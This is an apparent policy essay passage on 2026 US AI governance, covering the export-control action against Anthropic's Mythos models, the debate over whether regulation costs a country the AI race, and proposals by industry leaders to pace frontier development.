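In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, traces the federal government's change of direction to that announcement. In June Trump signed an executive order setting up a "voluntary framework" under which the government could review the most advanced models. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, explains that a review could last up to 30 days and that the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a supporting statute.

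On 12 June the Commerce Department used an existing export law to order Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models, presumably because it could not easily check every user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented. Congress wrote the law to control transfers of sensitive technology, and it is unclear whether using a model counts as a transfer.

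The outgoing Biden administration had already tried to apply export controls to models in January 2025, when it issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The June measures followed a demonstrated capability but preceded any known disaster. They also relied on general wording in an older law to cover something new, as in Canfil's satellite experiment. That wording left companies unsure what the government would allow, a drawback the experiment did not measure. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser,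 had described the approvals to Politico as an "almost vibes-based system".

By October the administration had still not published the framework. The order had promised a voluntary scheme, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that even the range of models it covers is unclear. The administration's main argument against regulation had been competition with China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) makes the same argument against the administration's own limits, warning that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

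### Would rules cost a country the race?

Abiri identifies three premises that the argument that regulation loses races needs, beyond the existence of a race: a temporary increase in speed must produce a lasting lead, rules must slow development enough to matter, and the security gained by arriving first must outweigh the dangers of building quickly with few safeguards. The argument implies that a country should win first and regulate afterwards, so it treats developing, deploying and then regulating as a policy as well as a description of what happens.

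Defenders of competitive development have a serious case. If one country will shape how people everywhere use very powerful AI, a democracy would be better than a dictatorship. Safety researchers may also need access to the most advanced models to study how they fail. And a leader's advantages may compound, while its safety discoveries are available to everyone, so a country that slows down could lose its position without making the world much safer.

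AI that helps build better AI strengthens the case. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In a hypothetical example, two countries each advance one unit a month, and one is six months ahead. The leader then reaches a level at which AI doubles its speed. By the time the follower reaches that level six months later, the leader has advanced another 12 units, so the gap in capability has doubled from six units to 12. The lead is still six months because the follower now moves at double speed too, but each month represents twice as much progress. A rule that delayed the leader by 90 days would halve the lead.

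#### How long a lead lasts

Abiri replies that leads in AI disappear quickly. In a public ranking where users compare anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These figures are now old, and they may exaggerate the convergence, because once the best models approach full marks on a test, it can no longer show how far apart they are.

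*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) explains how knowledge spreads between AI companies. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Competitors can also train their models on answers from a rival's model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this in more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

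However, a company that copies a leader's answers needs a leader to copy, so it may stay close behind without ever overtaking it. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, including in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines. Those leads depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. AI models spread more easily, but the chips that run them do not, so a lead in hardware may last much longer than a lead in algorithms. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would change this, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity.

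#### How much rules slow development

Abiri's evidence that good rules do not slow innovation is mixed. The best of it comes from finance, where British start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised about 15 percent more money. Some other examples are weaker. IBM reported faster data processing after adopting new standards, but those were its own internal practices. American drug regulators cut their median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9, which shows that regulation can become quicker, not that companies would be slower without it. A survey in which investors asked for clear rules was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Abiri also concedes that the American banking reforms after the 2008 crisis raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

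The Chinese record is more useful because it concerns AI. Abiri cites a report that the mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. This is evidence that rules can slow a leading company considerably, and it undermines the claim that American companies face an unregulated rival. By March 2025, 346 generative AI services had registered in China, so the system delayed early applicants but did not stop the industry.

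Rules differ in how much they slow AI development. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident within 15 days takes some staff time but hardly affects when a model is ready. A 30-day review delays a release by up to a month. A waiting period is meant to slow development, so its supporters can't rely on Abiri's claim that the trade-off between speed and safety is illusory.

#### Whether arriving first makes a country safer

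The premise about security is the hardest to test, because no country has yet won or lost such a race. Abiri argues that a careless leader mainly creates dangerous systems for others to steal or copy. The article's example is a leak of the weights of Meta's Llama 3, which Meta actually published, but the argument is still sound. A rival that steals a model gains its abilities without paying for the research, and a company in a hurry has less time for security.

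The ease of copying limits the benefits of both racing ahead and regulating at home. If models spread within months, the leader gains little by abandoning safeguards. But a domestic safety rule also protects people for only a few months, until a foreign company not bound by it can offer something similar. This favours rules that make models harder to steal, and agreements between countries, over rules that only delay a release at home.

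Abiri successfully refutes the claim that any regulation would make a country lose the race. For that claim to hold, all three premises must be true of the particular rule in question, and the premise about delay plainly fails for transparency laws like SB 53. The race argument is much stronger against a long unilateral pause, especially if AI soon speeds up its own development. Amodei accepts much of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep the chip controls. In his plan, those rules slow China and give American companies time to follow rules of their own.

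### Proposals to slow the leading companies

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would slow down the signatories' own employers, so they were asking for an outside rule that those companies had reasons not to adopt alone.

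Amodei published his first essay on the subject in September. In it, he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of development, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call.

The November essay suggests legislation. Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) summarises its main parts:

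- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, whether or not they planned to sell it.
- Government agencies, or organisations they licensed, would test models and could block a training run as well as a release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, much as examiners work inside banks.
- Companies would wait before using a new model to develop the next one.
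- A qualified agency would stop models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards.

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could go further in most areas. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on AI's capabilities relative to people. They proposed no waiting period and no enforcement, a serious omission judging by the race models.

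Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. From the other political direction, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already objected that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that the industry should not police itself. Karpf wants others to regulate the industry, while Sacks used the suspicion of self-interest to attack the regulation.

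The charge is plausible. A leading company benefits if everyone stops while it is ahead, and a large one can more easily afford resident evaluators and a government testing process. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, so it had a financial interest in its lead. But parts of the plan would hurt the leader most, because a waiting period restricts the company with the best model to learn from, and the capability thresholds would apply to that company first. Amodei also says that complying with the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits, which a company seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for.

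The final text of a law would be a better test of regulatory capture. Sacks would have a strong case if the law imposed the same fixed costs on small developers as on large ones, or let leading companies choose their own evaluators, and a weak case if the rules applied only at the frontier and an independent agency enforced them. Either way, Anthropic's motives do not show whether a waiting period would make AI safer.

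Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that their leaders want to pass an AI bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects only light rules to have a chance, because the bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its own successors without people but could soon. If he is right, a waiting period passed in 2027 might still come before fully automated AI development, though AI would already have begun to speed up the work.
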